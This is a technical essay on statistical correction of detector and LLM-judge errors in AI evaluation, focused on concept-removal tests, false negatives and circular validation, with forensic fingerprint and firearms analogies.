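PPI++ refines PPI by adjusting the weight given to the detector. It starts from the human figure of 4.0% and adds a fraction of the difference between the detector's two rates, 3.0% and 2.8%. A fraction of one gives ordinary PPI, and a fraction of one half gives 4.1%. The method picks the fraction that minimizes the estimate's variance. For a poor detector, that fraction is close to zero, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels, whereas the Rogan-Gladen correction would become unstable. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*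 (2026) cites a growing number of studies that use these methods to combine cheap model verdicts with a small amount of human feedback.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They proved that, when samples are large and the items to label are chosen at random, even ordinary PPI has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also tested both on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge and human votes on only 10% of the comparisons.

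| Method | Width of the 90% interval, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| PPI++ | 0.27–0.30 |
| PPI | 0.35–0.44 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.76–0.96 |

Rogan-Gladen did so badly because the judges were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. Its interval covered most of the scale, which makes it useless. PPI++ didn't do very well either. The labeled 10% came to between 41 and 49 votes, and a simple average of that many votes already has a 90% interval about 0.25 wide, so the judges seem to have added nothing to the PPI++ estimate.

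Lee and colleagues worked out when applying the Rogan-Gladen correction to a detector is better than having people label a random sample and ignoring the detector. Their condition assumes that the detector can score unlimited outputs. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% even at a base rate of 50%, where the detector helps most. At a base rate of 1%, both must be about 99%. With NudeNet's rates, the condition holds only for base rates between roughly 4% and 20%, and then only narrowly. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

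PPI++ can't do worse than human labels alone in large samples, but its gains are limited. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that correction cannot save more than half of the human labels when a judge is no more accurate than the systems it evaluates. A removal test with a detector that meets this condition would still need at least half as many human labels as it would without the detector, whichever formula the researchers choose.

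### Whether errors cancel in comparisons

In many removal papers, the only question is which method is better. Researchers might defend using an uncorrected detector for this by arguing that the same detector scores every method, so its errors affect all of them alike and the ranking stays fair.

If the detector has the same error rates on every model, this is right. The false positive rate drops out when one apparent rate is subtracted from another, which leaves

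difference in apparent rates = J × difference in true rates

Any detector that does better than guessing has a positive J, so with enough outputs the better method gets the better score. But the detector shrinks the gap between the methods' rates, which makes a real difference harder to tell from chance. It also distorts the ratio between the rates. Methods that leave nudity in 1% and 0.1% of images differ tenfold, but NudeNet would flag 0.81% and 0.30%, less than a threefold difference.

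The defense fails if the error rates differ between models. The table uses NudeNet's measured rates for method A throughout and changes one thing at a time for method B.

| Detector's errors on method B | True rates, A and B | Apparent rates, A and B | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as on A | 10% and 5% | 5.9% and 3.1% | Correct |
| Sensitivity falls from 57% to 28% | 10% and 15% | 5.9% and 4.5% | Reversed |
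| False positive rate rises from 0.24% to 5% | 10% and 5% | 5.9% and 7.6% | Reversed |

In the middle row, B leaves more nudity, but in a form that NudeNet tends to miss. In the bottom row, B removes more nudity but produces blurs and odd textures that NudeNet wrongly flags as nudity.

The comparison between an original model and its altered version is especially sensitive to differences in the classifier's error rates on the two models. If NudeNet's error rates are equal on both, the corrected 2023 counts show nudity falling by 84%, almost the same as the published 83%. If its sensitivity were half as high on the altered model as on the original, the same counts would mean a fall of 69%. There is reason to suspect a drop in sensitivity, because Llama Guard had a higher miss rate on altered models and *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark for concept removal, found that object classifiers did well on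 the original model's images but much worse on altered models' images.

The VisualErase results include scores from two detectors, the researchers' rule and NudeNet, on the same removal methods. Under TINA+, the rule found nudity in 47.5% of cases for both SalUn and STEREO, two earlier methods, while NudeNet flagged 73.7% for SalUn and 97.5% for STEREO. If each detector had the same error rates on both models, NudeNet would be unlikely to show a 24-point gap by chance when the rule showed none. At least one detector's error rates therefore probably differ between the two models. VisualErase still came first by a wide margin on both measures, so a method with a large enough lead can rank first even when a detector is inaccurate.

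Research on language models that judge other language models supports the same conclusion. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), three different models came first on one benchmark, depending on which of five judges did the scoring. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) corrected a leaderboard for known judge biases, which reversed the order of about one in ten pairs of models. However, *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* cites work by Brocai and Becker (2026), who found that disagreements concentrate on pairs of similar quality, which limits the harm to the ranking as a whole. This is less reassuring for concept removal, because new methods often beat old ones by only a point or two.

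A narrower version of the defense is that a bias is harmless if its direction is known. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a safeguard for models that process speech, compared its automated judge with human labels on 500 responses. The judge wrongly flagged 43 safe responses and missed three unsafe ones. The paper concludes that its results overstate the remaining risk and, if anything, understate the improvement.

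The claim about the remaining risk is sound if the sample is representative. The claim about the improvement also depends on whether the judge's error changed once the safeguard was added. If the judge overstated the risk by more before the safeguard than after it, the improvement would look too large. The claim is still plausible here, because all 43 false alarms were refusals that went on to discuss the topic harmlessly, and a safeguarded model presumably refuses more often. To confirm it, the researchers would have to count the false alarms separately for responses with and without the safeguard.

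### The dispute over reusing one calibration set

Both corrections need a calibration set, which is a set of outputs labeled by both people and the detector. Because labeling is expensive, evaluators may want to label one set and use the results for every model in a comparison.

Lee and colleagues argue that sensitivity and specificity are properties of the detector, so they should carry over to new outputs when the same detector runs with the same prompt, even if the base rate is different. If they do, the Rogan-Gladen estimate stays unbiased but the PPI estimate does not.

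PPI and Rogan-Gladen can give very different estimates after a concept is removed. Suppose researchers label images from the original model and find that 30% contain nudity, while NudeNet flags 17.2% of all the images. PPI therefore adds 12.8 points to NudeNet's rate. In the altered model, the true rate is 2% and NudeNet flags 1.4% of images, so PPI with the old labels gives an estimate of about 14%. Rogan-Gladen gives the correct 2%, as long as NudeNet's error rates haven't changed.

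Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, challenges that last condition. If the error rates change between models, reusing them adds the mismatch, divided by J, to the comparison. Switching to PPI++ doesn't help, because a version of it that works with another model's labels is the Rogan-Gladen formula. In one of Fiedler's simulations, J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, and applying the same correction to both gave a less accurate result than applying none.

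Fiedler also compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with known answers. Two other models judged whether each answer was correct. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points.

| Subject and judge | True lead | Uncorrected | Rogan-Gladen, shared labels | PPI++, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
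| Math, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

In all four rows, the shared correction put the wrong model ahead, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. In biology, the judges barely separated Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (J was 0.09 and 0.18) but did better with Qwen's (0.38 and 0.53). Using separate labels for each model didn't make Rogan-Gladen usable there, because its intervals became about 100 points wide. PPI++ put the right model ahead but made the lead roughly three times too large.

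Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model and reusing labels only if the values are close. This check can fail. In the math results, the measured values of J were compatible with no difference between the models, but reusing labels still produced a false winner because the models were so nearly tied that a small mismatch in J was enough to cause one.

The two papers agree on the algebra but differ over whether stable or unstable error rates are more common. Lee and colleagues prove what follows if the rates are stable, and Fiedler shows what follows if they aren't. Most of the evidence favors Fiedler. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that judges' bias toward or against long answers varies by model family, so a correction tuned on one company's models may not suit another's. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that the accuracy of safety judges varied with the model that wrote the response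 and the attack that prompted it, although its human labels cover only responses that an automated judge had already flagged.

Removal gives even more reason for caution because it deliberately changes the kind of output the detector has to judge. Labels from the original model are therefore a poor basis for correcting the altered model's score, and it is doubtful whether labels from one removal method can be used to correct the score for another. Prompts also matter. NudeNet flagged 1.7% of one altered model's outputs on ordinary prompts and 30.5% under an attack. Reusing labels is easiest to defend between closely related models, such as two training runs of one removal method tested on the same prompts, and even then only after checking fresh labels from each.

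## False negatives and the claim that a concept is gone

Claiming that nudity is gone from a model is like making a forensic elimination, in which an examiner rules out a possible source. The claim can be wrong if the classifier gives a false negative, missing nudity in the model's output. Forensic scientists have studied false eliminations much less than false matches.

### Untested eliminations in forensic science

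Cuellar argues that forensic reform focused on false identifications and left eliminations largely untested. Of the 28 firearms studies she and her colleagues had reviewed, she found that only 45% reported both a false positive rate and a false negative rate. Another 20% did not separate the two kinds of error, and the remaining 35% either reported no error rates or found no errors. These percentages must be approximate, because none gives a whole number of studies.

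The false positive rate and the false negative rate are each uninformative without the other, because an examiner who ruled out a match for every pair would have a false positive rate of zero and still be useless.

Examiners can make mistakes even on eliminations that seem too obvious to need testing. Two cartridge cases that differ in class characteristics, which are design features such as the size and shape of parts, can't have come from the same gun. But Cuellar points out that examiners in the FBI/Ames study attributed a third of their eliminations to class differences, although none of the pairs differed in class. Those eliminations may still have been correct, but the stated reason was wrong. In another study, 29 of 67 participants (43%) failed to eliminate a pair that the researchers had designed to differ in class.

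Cuellar traces the neglect partly to the law. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer". In a 2004 fingerprint case, *United States v. Mitchell*, a federal appeals court explicitly treated false positives as the error that matters.

Cuellar accepts that convicting an innocent person might be worse than letting a guilty one go, but she argues that a test of a method's validity still has to cover both errors. This seems right, since a court can't weigh the harm of an error without knowing how often it happens. False eliminations can also help to convict innocent people. Suppose police believe that one of three guns fired a bullet. If an examiner correctly eliminates one and wrongly eliminates the gun that fired it, suspicion falls on the owner of the third.

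### Why the costs reverse for concept removal

The more dangerous mistake in a removal test is to report that a concept is absent when it is still there. A developer may release the altered model because of that result, leaving users exposed to content the developer believes is gone. A false alarm is less serious, though it makes a good removal method look worse than it is and may lead to unnecessary work. A detector that never flagged anything would give every removal method a perfect score, including one that did nothing.

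Researchers who present a removal method also have more reason to look for false alarms than for misses. For example, *TEA* shows pictures of clothed people that NudeNet flagged because of bare skin on the upper chest, midriff or shoulders. With LlavaGuard as the detector, the share of images flagged after removal falls well below 1% on two sets of adversarial prompts. Most of the remaining NudeNet flags may indeed be errors, as the paper claims. But checking flagged images cannot reveal misses, which are among the unflagged images and each improve the method's score. Liu and colleagues, in a study of evaluation itself, showed that NudeNet overlooks more than a quarter of images with obvious nudity.

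### When false positives matter more

When a researcher claims that an attack can bring a removed concept back, the evidence is the "present" verdicts, so false positives make the attack look stronger than it is. *VisualErase* uses a decision rule designed to avoid false positives, at the expense of some false negatives. That rule would suit a paper presenting an attack, but *VisualErase* uses it to show that its own removal method withstands attacks, and false negatives are the more serious error for that claim.

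False positives are also the greater danger in tests of whether the altered model can still draw what it was supposed to keep. VisualErase found that an ImageNet classifier often labels fishing scenes, blurred objects and generic fish as tench, a species of fish. These mistakes would make a successful removal of tench look incomplete, so the paper gives no detailed scores for it. If tench were instead something the model was supposed to keep, the same mistakes could hide the fact that the model no longer draws it.

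A company that uses a detector to block outputs has to worry about false positives as well as false negatives, because every false positive blocks a harmless picture from reaching a user.

### What the detector overlooks and what the test never draws out

A removal test can miss a concept in two ways. The detector may overlook it in an output, or the outputs may not contain it even though the model would have produced it under other conditions. People can label the outputs to measure how often the detector overlooks the concept, but their labels don't cover outputs that the test never generated. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that a measured rate of harmful output depends both on the model and on how the researchers prompted it, sampled its outputs and scored them.

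The random seed is a simple example. It determines the noise an image generator starts from, so one prompt gives a different picture with each seed. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested nudity removal on 200 prompts, first with one fixed seed per prompt and then with 20 random ones. They counted an image as a failure if the nudity classifier Open-NSFW2 scored it above 0.5. For the prompts that had passed with the fixed seed, they measured how often other seeds produced a failure. FMN in the table is another removal method, like UCE, ESD and SalUn.

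| Model | Failures, one seed | Failures, 20 seeds | Failures with other seeds, for prompts that first passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Stable Diffusion v1.4) | 84.5% | 85.2% | 70% |
| FMN | 76.0% | 81.1% | 55% |
| UCE | 35.5% | 33.5% | 25% |
| ESD | 14.0% | 12.8% | 7% |
| SalUn | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1% |

The first two columns of figures are close, so one seed per prompt is enough for a fair estimate of the average failure rate, but not to show that a particular prompt is safe. The paper emphasizes that nudity returned in up to 55% of images from prompts that had passed, but that figure is for FMN. FMN failed on three-quarters of the prompts with a single seed, so the single-seed test had already shown that it had not removed nudity.

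ESD's 7% is more worrying because ESD looked fairly successful. If every prompt that had passed had the same 7% failure rate, someone who generated 20 images from one of them would have about a 77% chance of getting at least one failure. But some prompts are probably much riskier than others, so the chance would be lower for most of them.

People who want the removed content can also search for prompts or other inputs that bring it back. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tested seven removal methods on ten kinds of object and three art styles. With plain prompts, classifiers found the removed concept in at most 4.4% of any method's images. Two of the methods, RECE and STEREO, looked almost equally good, at 4.0% and 0.0%. When the researchers searched for inputs to restore the concept, the rate rose to 58.2% for RECE but only 6.3% for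 STEREO.

Language models have a similar problem. *Leak@k* (2025) notes that most unlearning tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next word, so each question always gets the same answer. If the model samples randomly instead, a user who repeats a question may eventually get an answer the test never produced.

The amount of reasoning and the format of the request can matter too. *R-TOFU* (2025) tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One unlearning method seemed to have worked completely by the fourth round of training, but the model still gave much of the supposedly forgotten information when the researchers cut its reasoning short or skipped it. In Balaji and colleagues' tests, attacks that presented written requests as pictures recovered up to 58–69% of the harmful behavior that text-based removal had suppressed.

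### What zero flags can show

Suppose a detector flags none of 1,000 independent outputs from a model. If its long-run flag rate on that model's outputs is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000, which is 5% when p is about 0.3%. At any higher rate, the test would have produced at least one flag more than 95% of the time, so 0.3% is a reasonable upper limit on the flag rate.

Statisticians call the general version the rule of three because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of outputs. The exact formula requires 299 outputs without a flag to rule out a rate of 1%.

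This limit applies to the flagged rate, not to the true rate of forbidden content. The flagged rate is at least the sensitivity times the true rate, which gives

upper limit on the true rate ≈ 3 / (number of outputs × sensitivity)

Llama Guard's sensitivity on altered models was about 26%. At that sensitivity, if it flagged none of 1,000 outputs, the true rate of outputs it should have flagged could still be as high as about 1.2%. We don't need to know the false positive rate, because false positives could only add flags, and in this case there are none. The table repeats the calculation for other measured sensitivities.

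| Detector | Sensitivity | Upper limit after no flags in 1,000 | Unflagged outputs needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect detector | 100% | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| NudeNet on generated images | 57% | 0.5% | 5,300 |
| Llama Guard on altered models | 26% | 1.2% | 11,500 |
| Q16 on generated nudity | 6% | 5.2% | 52,000 |

These limits are calculated as if the sensitivity were known exactly, but it is always an estimate. Llama Guard's sensitivity of 26% was measured on so few harmful answers that the true figure could be as low as 11%, which would raise its limit from 1.2% to 2.7%.

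The same calculation applies to VisualErase, whose rule found no nudity in 118 cases under the UDA attack, giving a reported attack success rate of 0%. If the rule detected nudity perfectly, the upper limit on the true success rate would be 2.5%. At the rule's measured sensitivity of 79%, the limit is 3.2%, and at the lowest plausible sensitivity, 54%, it is 4.6%.

The outputs must also be independent. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) proposes a protocol for testing automated evaluators. Its control test produced no false signals in 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-signal rate. Counting each component separately under each test condition gives 54 units and a limit of 5.4%, but the paper bases its safety claim on the 20 components. Similarly, if 1,000 images came from 50 prompts, and each prompt's images were either all clean or all forbidden, the upper limit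 on the rate of forbidden images would be about 6% even if a perfect detector flagged none.

A published "0%" may include some flags, since four in 1,000 is 0% when rounded to the nearest whole percent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines AI developers' published safety results and warns that 0% is ambiguous without the number of trials and the rounding rule.

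A test without flags still has some value. Kaur asks how far such a result should shift the odds between two possible rates of harmful output. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a run of 520 prompts without a flag cuts the odds of the higher rate about 14-fold. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same run cuts the odds by only about a quarter. Kaur's rates count only outputs that the scoring rule marks as harmful, so a detector that misses harmful outputs weakens the evidence. If the detector catches 26% of them, true rates of 1% and 0.5% become flagged rates of 0.26% and 0.13%, and the 520 prompts only halve the odds. When the number of prompts is fixed, a more sensitive detector is therefore one of the few ways to get stronger evidence.

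### When the detector stays silent

Calculating the upper limit requires dividing by the sensitivity, so the sensitivity must first be shown to be above zero for the content in question. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a case in which it may have been zero. The case involved a chatbot that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but a human reviewer confirmed 23 distinct defects.

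The Rogan-Gladen correction can't help when the apparent rate is zero. Its numerator is then the specificity minus one, which is zero or negative. For any detector that does better than guessing, the corrected rate is therefore also zero or negative, no matter how many defects there are.

The rule of three can't set an upper limit on the true rate either. The check caught none of the 23 defects, so its sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 13%. Calculating the upper limit means dividing by the lowest plausible sensitivity, which is zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that in this case only independent human data can show how common the problem is.

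The underlying detector, a language model judge, noted suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the quality check failed none of them. The check failed a conversation only when the chatbot crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule, and it did not use the judge's quality scores.

A removal detector can also produce false negatives if its decision rule is incomplete. NudeNet may detect a body part with high confidence, but the image still counts as clean if that part isn't among the labels the researchers count as nudity.

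One reviewer found the 23 defects in test conversations that deliberately included many difficult situations, so the count doesn't measure how often the chatbot fails with ordinary customers. The problem with correcting a zero would be the same with two defects or 200.

### From "not flagged" to "not in the model"

A score of zero directly supports only the claim that the detector flagged nothing. To claim that the altered model did not produce the concept during the test, researchers need to know the detector's sensitivity on that model's outputs, including its lowest plausible value. Sensitivity is hard to measure when removal works well, because few outputs containing the concept remain to test the detector on. People would have to read a random sample of the unflagged outputs, and the sample may need to be large.

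Even with an accurate detector, claiming that a model will not produce the concept in use requires testing the prompts, seeds and settings that ordinary users are likely to choose, and making serious attempts to bring the concept back. A failed attempt can be much stronger evidence than a long run of plain prompts without a flag. Kaur gives the hypothetical example of an attack that succeeds 90% of the time on an unsafe model and 10% of the time on a safe one. A single failure divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If plain prompts were flagged 0.1% of the time on an unsafe model and 0.05% of the time on a safe one, about 4,400 in a row without a flag would provide the same evidence. If the attack succeeded equally often on safe and unsafe models, its failure would provide no evidence.

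The strongest claim about removal is that the concept is no longer in the model. Lu and colleagues distinguish between a model that has lost the ability to draw a concept and one that can still draw it but is steered away from doing so. Both can produce a coherent picture without a dog for the prompt "a picture of a dog", so ordinary outputs aren't enough to tell the two apart.

Some of the tests that Lu and colleagues used to look for remaining knowledge also supply part of the concept. In one, the original model carried out the first 10 of 50 drawing steps and the altered model finished the picture. STEREO's detection rate rose from 0.0% with plain prompts to 21.2%, but the original model may already have sketched much of the concept. In another, the altered model filled in a missing part of a picture, and the classifier judged the whole picture. The classifier found the concept in 62%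 to 69% of the pictures for every method, but it could often have recognized the concept from the existing part.

A fairer test added randomness while the model was drawing and gave it no picture to work from. In this test, the concept appeared in 30.7% of images from one version of ESD, compared with 3.6% for plain prompts. STEREO's rate was 1.1%. The researchers kept the image that best matched the concept from several attempts, so these figures overstate how often it would appear in a single attempt, but they show that this version of ESD could still draw it.

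The best control is a model that never learned the concept. In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) trained a reference model only on the data to be kept. They trained other models on all the data, then used six removal methods to make them forget the rest. After the researchers reordered the answer options, the altered models still answered 25% of the supposedly forgotten science questions correctly, compared with 6% for the reference model. The 25% alone would mean little, since guessing among four options gives the same score, but the gap suggests that some of the knowledge remained.

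Khan and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity. Among 170 altered models that still did well on the data they were meant to keep, 78% had moved closer to the reference in their test scores, but 94% had moved farther from it in their internal activity. Models that give similar answers can therefore be quite different internally. The greater distance doesn't prove that the altered models still held the information they were meant to forget, because removal can change a model's internal activity in other ways too.

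Xiahou and colleagues compare the internal features that respond most strongly to a concept before and after removal. If different features respond afterward, the model is processing the prompt differently. A model that had lost the concept would do this, but so could one that had learned to avoid it.

Khan and colleagues needed little compute to build their reference model because the forgotten data came from a small, late stage of training. Nudity and painting styles enter an image generator during its main training, so a proper reference would have to be trained from scratch on data without them. Filtering could still miss some of the unwanted data, as the explicit images generated by Stable Diffusion 2.0 suggest.

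## Circular validation

In May 2004 the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, because its examiners had matched him to a fingerprint on a bag of detonators linked to the Madrid train bombings. About two weeks later Spanish police identified the print as that of an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, and the FBI withdrew its match. Three FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert had all agreed that the print was Mayfield's. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, 2006) traced the mistake partly to circular reasoning, in which the examiners worked "backward" from Mayfield's clear print to the murky one from Madrid.

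The investigators had Daoud's prints, so they could check the features that the FBI had relied on, and they reported the results in a chapter titled *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*. The first examiner had charted 15 places where a ridge in the Madrid print seemed to end or split just as one did in Mayfield's. Ten were real features that Daoud's and Mayfield's fingers happened to share, at least roughly. The other five did not exist on Daoud's finger, and the Madrid print offered little or no support for them.

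The examiner had marked seven features in the Madrid print to search the FBI's database before he saw Mayfield's print. Afterward, he changed the type or position of five of them to fit Mayfield's print better, although four of those five had been right the first time.

The Inspector General recommended that examiners record what they see in an unclear print before comparing it with a known one. The FBI Laboratory had adopted this rule by 2011, when the Inspector General published *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations*.

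### What makes a test circular

Validation is circular when the evidence that a concept was removed, or that a detector works, depends on the thing being tested. If NudeNet misses a nude figure, that is an ordinary error, which a fair test counts but a circular test may hide. A circular test can also reach the right answer. Even if Mayfield had left the print, the features copied from his known print would have been worthless as evidence.

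Circularity also differs from examiner bias, in which a person's knowledge or expectations affect their judgment. The Mayfield examination had both problems. A removal test can be circular even if no person judges anything, because the dependence may lie in the software or the data. Blinding, which hides information that could sway an examiner, does not remove that dependence.

### When the detector guides the removal

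In the simplest case, a removal method uses a detector during training and is then evaluated with the same detector. Komaei Koma and colleagues scored the same altered models using the detector that had guided the removal, a different detector, and human judges, so the effect of reusing the detector can be measured.

One technique adds the nudity detector NudeNet to an existing removal method. At each training step, the model generates 20 pictures from different random noise, NudeNet scores them, and the training works on the four with the highest scores. This concentrates a limited number of changes on the noise patterns that still produce nudity. But a nude picture that NudeNet misses gets a low score, so it has little effect on the training. If NudeNet also scores the finished model, it will probably miss similar pictures again.

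To avoid this problem, the researchers used Open-NSFW2 for their main results. They put NudeNet's scores in an appendix as a deliberate check of what happens when the same detector is used for both guidance and scoring. The table shows how many images each judge counted as nude with and without NudeNet's guidance. The detectors scored 4,000 images per model, and people labeled 2,000.

| Removal method | NudeNet | Open-NSFW2 | People |
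|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 227 to 18 (−92%) | 491 to 60 (−88%) | 491 to 24 (−95%) |
| ESD | 212 to 93 (−56%) | 510 to 201 (−61%) | 480 to 55 (−89%) |
| EAP | 395 to 276 (−30%) | 1,142 to 638 (−44%) | 739 to 372 (−50%) |
| Receler | 251 to 102 (−59%) | 693 to 326 (−53%) | 660 to 435 (−34%) |

Guidance reduced the number of flagged ACE images by 92% according to NudeNet and 88% according to Open-NSFW2, so about 95% of the proportional gain remains when the detector changes. If NudeNet's count had also fallen by 88%, 28 flagged images would have remained instead of 18, and a gap of ten images in 4,000 could be chance. Open-NSFW2 still flagged 1.5% of the guided images, compared with NudeNet's 0.45%. But it also flagged more than twice as many images as NudeNet from the unguided version of ACE, so most of that difference is not due to circularity.

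Across the four methods, guidance reduced nudity by an average of 59% according to NudeNet, 61% according to Open-NSFW2 and 67% according to people. The circular score therefore did not overstate the average gain.

Receler is the exception, with a much smaller improvement by human judgment than by NudeNet's. People found nudity in 21.8% of the guided model's images, while NudeNet flagged 2.6%. NudeNet flagged about the same share of guided ESD's images, 2.3%, but people found nudity in only 2.8% of guided ESD's images. Circular scoring could produce this discrepancy, although one case out of four is weak evidence that it did.

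NudeNet also missed a lot of nudity in models altered without its guidance. On the original model, it flagged 67.5% of images and people found nudity in 90%, so its count was three-quarters of theirs. On the four models altered without its guidance, its count was only about a fifth to a quarter of theirs. This is the most direct evidence so far that NudeNet's sensitivity drops after removal, whether or not it guided the removal. Part of the drop could come from different definitions, if altered models tend to produce partial nudity that people count and NudeNet's rule does not.

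The human labels also have problems. They came from five students, and the paper gives neither their rate of agreement nor a rule for settling disagreements. The students saw pictures from 100 prompts, while the detectors scored pictures from 200. For unguided ACE, the paper reports a count of 491 out of 2,000 in the human results and 491 out of 4,000 in the Open-NSFW2 results. The match may be a coincidence or a copying error. Even if the true human count was half as large, guidance would still have cut nudity by 90%.

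Komaei Koma and colleagues also replaced NudeNet with CLIP as the guide and scored the results with Open-NSFW2. The number of flagged images rose only slightly, from 60 to 78 for ACE, 201 to 210 for ESD, 638 to 644 for EAP and 326 to 377 for Receler. They also tried adding visual noise to the training pictures before NudeNet scored them. The highest noise level cut NudeNet's average confidence from 0.77 to 0.25, but guided ACE still had only about half as many flagged images (254) as the unguided version. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on NudeNet's quirks.

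NudeNet's count for the models that CLIP guided is missing. If NudeNet flagged many more images from those models than from the models it guided itself, and Open-NSFW2 flagged similar numbers from both, the excess would directly measure circularity.

The effect may be small here because the method used NudeNet only to choose which pictures to work on and never trained the model specifically to lower NudeNet's score. A method that did would have more opportunity to produce pictures that NudeNet passes but people still recognize as nude, so these results don't show that scoring with the same detector is safe in general.

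### When the detector builds the training data

*VisualErase* uses detectors before training begins. To remove Taylor Swift, the researchers made pairs of pictures, one of her and one of the same scene with an invented person's face. The GIPHY Celebrity Detector located her face, an image generator redrew it, and the same detector checked that it no longer recognized Swift in the copy. All 300 copies passed this check, and the researchers selected 50. They trained the model to turn pictures of Swift into the copies, then used the same detector to count how often she still appeared in the model's pictures.

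This test partly repeats a condition the training data had already met. If the detector missed a likeness that a person would notice, that likeness could get into the training pictures and also be left out of the final count. Under the TINA+ attack, the detector recognized Swift in 6% of VisualErase's outputs and 94% of STEREO's. Overlooked likenesses seem unlikely to explain a gap that large, but the score alone can't rule it out.

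The researchers looked at all eight outputs the detector flagged under three other attacks and saw no real resemblance to Swift. To find likenesses the detector missed, people would have to look at the unflagged outputs, ideally with help from a face-recognition system that was not used to make the training pairs.

For nudity, NudeNet located the bare body parts in 109 pictures, and an image editor painted clothes over them. Any part that NudeNet missed would stay bare in the "clothed" copy unless the researchers noticed it, and training would then teach the model to leave it bare.

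Under the UDA attack, VisualErase did worse on NudeNet's scores, with 30.5% flagged, than STEREO (25.4%) or SalUn (13.4%). It does much better by the paper's main rule, which uses NudeNet only for borderline cases, so its good result is not explained simply by the use of NudeNet in both the method and its evaluation.

### When the removal and the detector share an embedding

CLIP's embeddings, the numerical forms in which it represents images and text, are hard to avoid in this field. Stable Diffusion v1.4 processes its prompts with CLIP's text network, and both Q16 and the replacement detector that Liu and colleagues trained are built on CLIP. LLaVA-1.5 also uses CLIP to process images, so replacing Q16 with a judge based on LLaVA-1.5 would change less than it seems.

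Suppose a removal method trains a model until its pictures are far from the word "nude" in CLIP's embedding space, and a detector then measures how close the pictures are to the same word. A low score only confirms that the training reached its goal. A picture can move away from the word because its background or texture changed, even if the figure in it is still recognizably naked.

The style experiments by Komaei Koma and colleagues avoid the worst circularity because CLIP guided the removal of ten styles but the UnlearnCanvas classifier scored it. With guidance, the average share of images in which the style was gone rose from 95.2% to 99.3% for EAP and from 95.5% to 96.1% for ESD. ACE and Receler had already reached 100% without guidance, so the classifier could not detect any improvement.

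The paper used the same CLIP model to measure how well pictures match their prompts. When CLIP also guided the removal of nudity, this measure was not independent of the guidance. However, all four CLIP-guided models scored slightly lower on it than the NudeNet-guided ones, so the overlap gave them no visible advantage.

### When the detector picks the test prompts

The full I2P collection is not circular with respect to NudeNet, because its prompts were chosen before NudeNet was run. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023), who introduced the collection in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, searched Lexica, a website of AI-generated pictures and their prompts, for terms related to seven kinds of inappropriate content. Lexica ranks pictures by how similar their CLIP embeddings are to that of the search term, so CLIP, on which Q16 is built, influenced the choice of prompts. They then generated pictures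 from each prompt and recorded how often Q16 and NudeNet flagged them.

The problem begins when researchers use those records to choose a smaller test set. *To Generate or Not?* (2024), which introduced the UDA attack, used 142 I2P prompts with high NudeNet scores for nudity. *Ring-A-Bell* started from 95 prompts for which NudeNet had flagged more than half of the pictures.

A test set chosen in this way contains few examples of the nudity that NudeNet misses. If a model produces nudity from 200 prompts and NudeNet detects it for only 100 of them, a test set based on NudeNet's flags contains just those 100. A removal method could prevent nudity for all of them, leave the other 100 unchanged, and get a perfect score. Using a better detector or human labels to score the results would not help, because the test never generates images from the other 100 prompts.

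Choosing prompts by their results also creates an artificial improvement, because some prompts qualify by chance. In results from Komaei Koma and colleagues, Open-NSFW2 flagged the original model's picture for 169 of 200 prompts when each had one fixed seed. Their figures imply that about 88% of the pictures made from those 169 prompts with other seeds were also flagged. If researchers kept only the 169 prompts and used their 100% flag rate as the baseline, a removal method that did nothing would seem to reduce nudity by about 12%. Generating new pictures with both the original and altered models on the same prompts avoids this.

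The Mayfield case involved the same kind of selection. The FBI's computer had searched millions of prints for those most like the Madrid print, so it was likely to find a close resemblance even though the true source was not in the database. One fingerprint expert told the Inspector General that he had seen 25 to 30 mistaken identifications in 14 years on a certification board, and that all but one involved candidates from a computer search.

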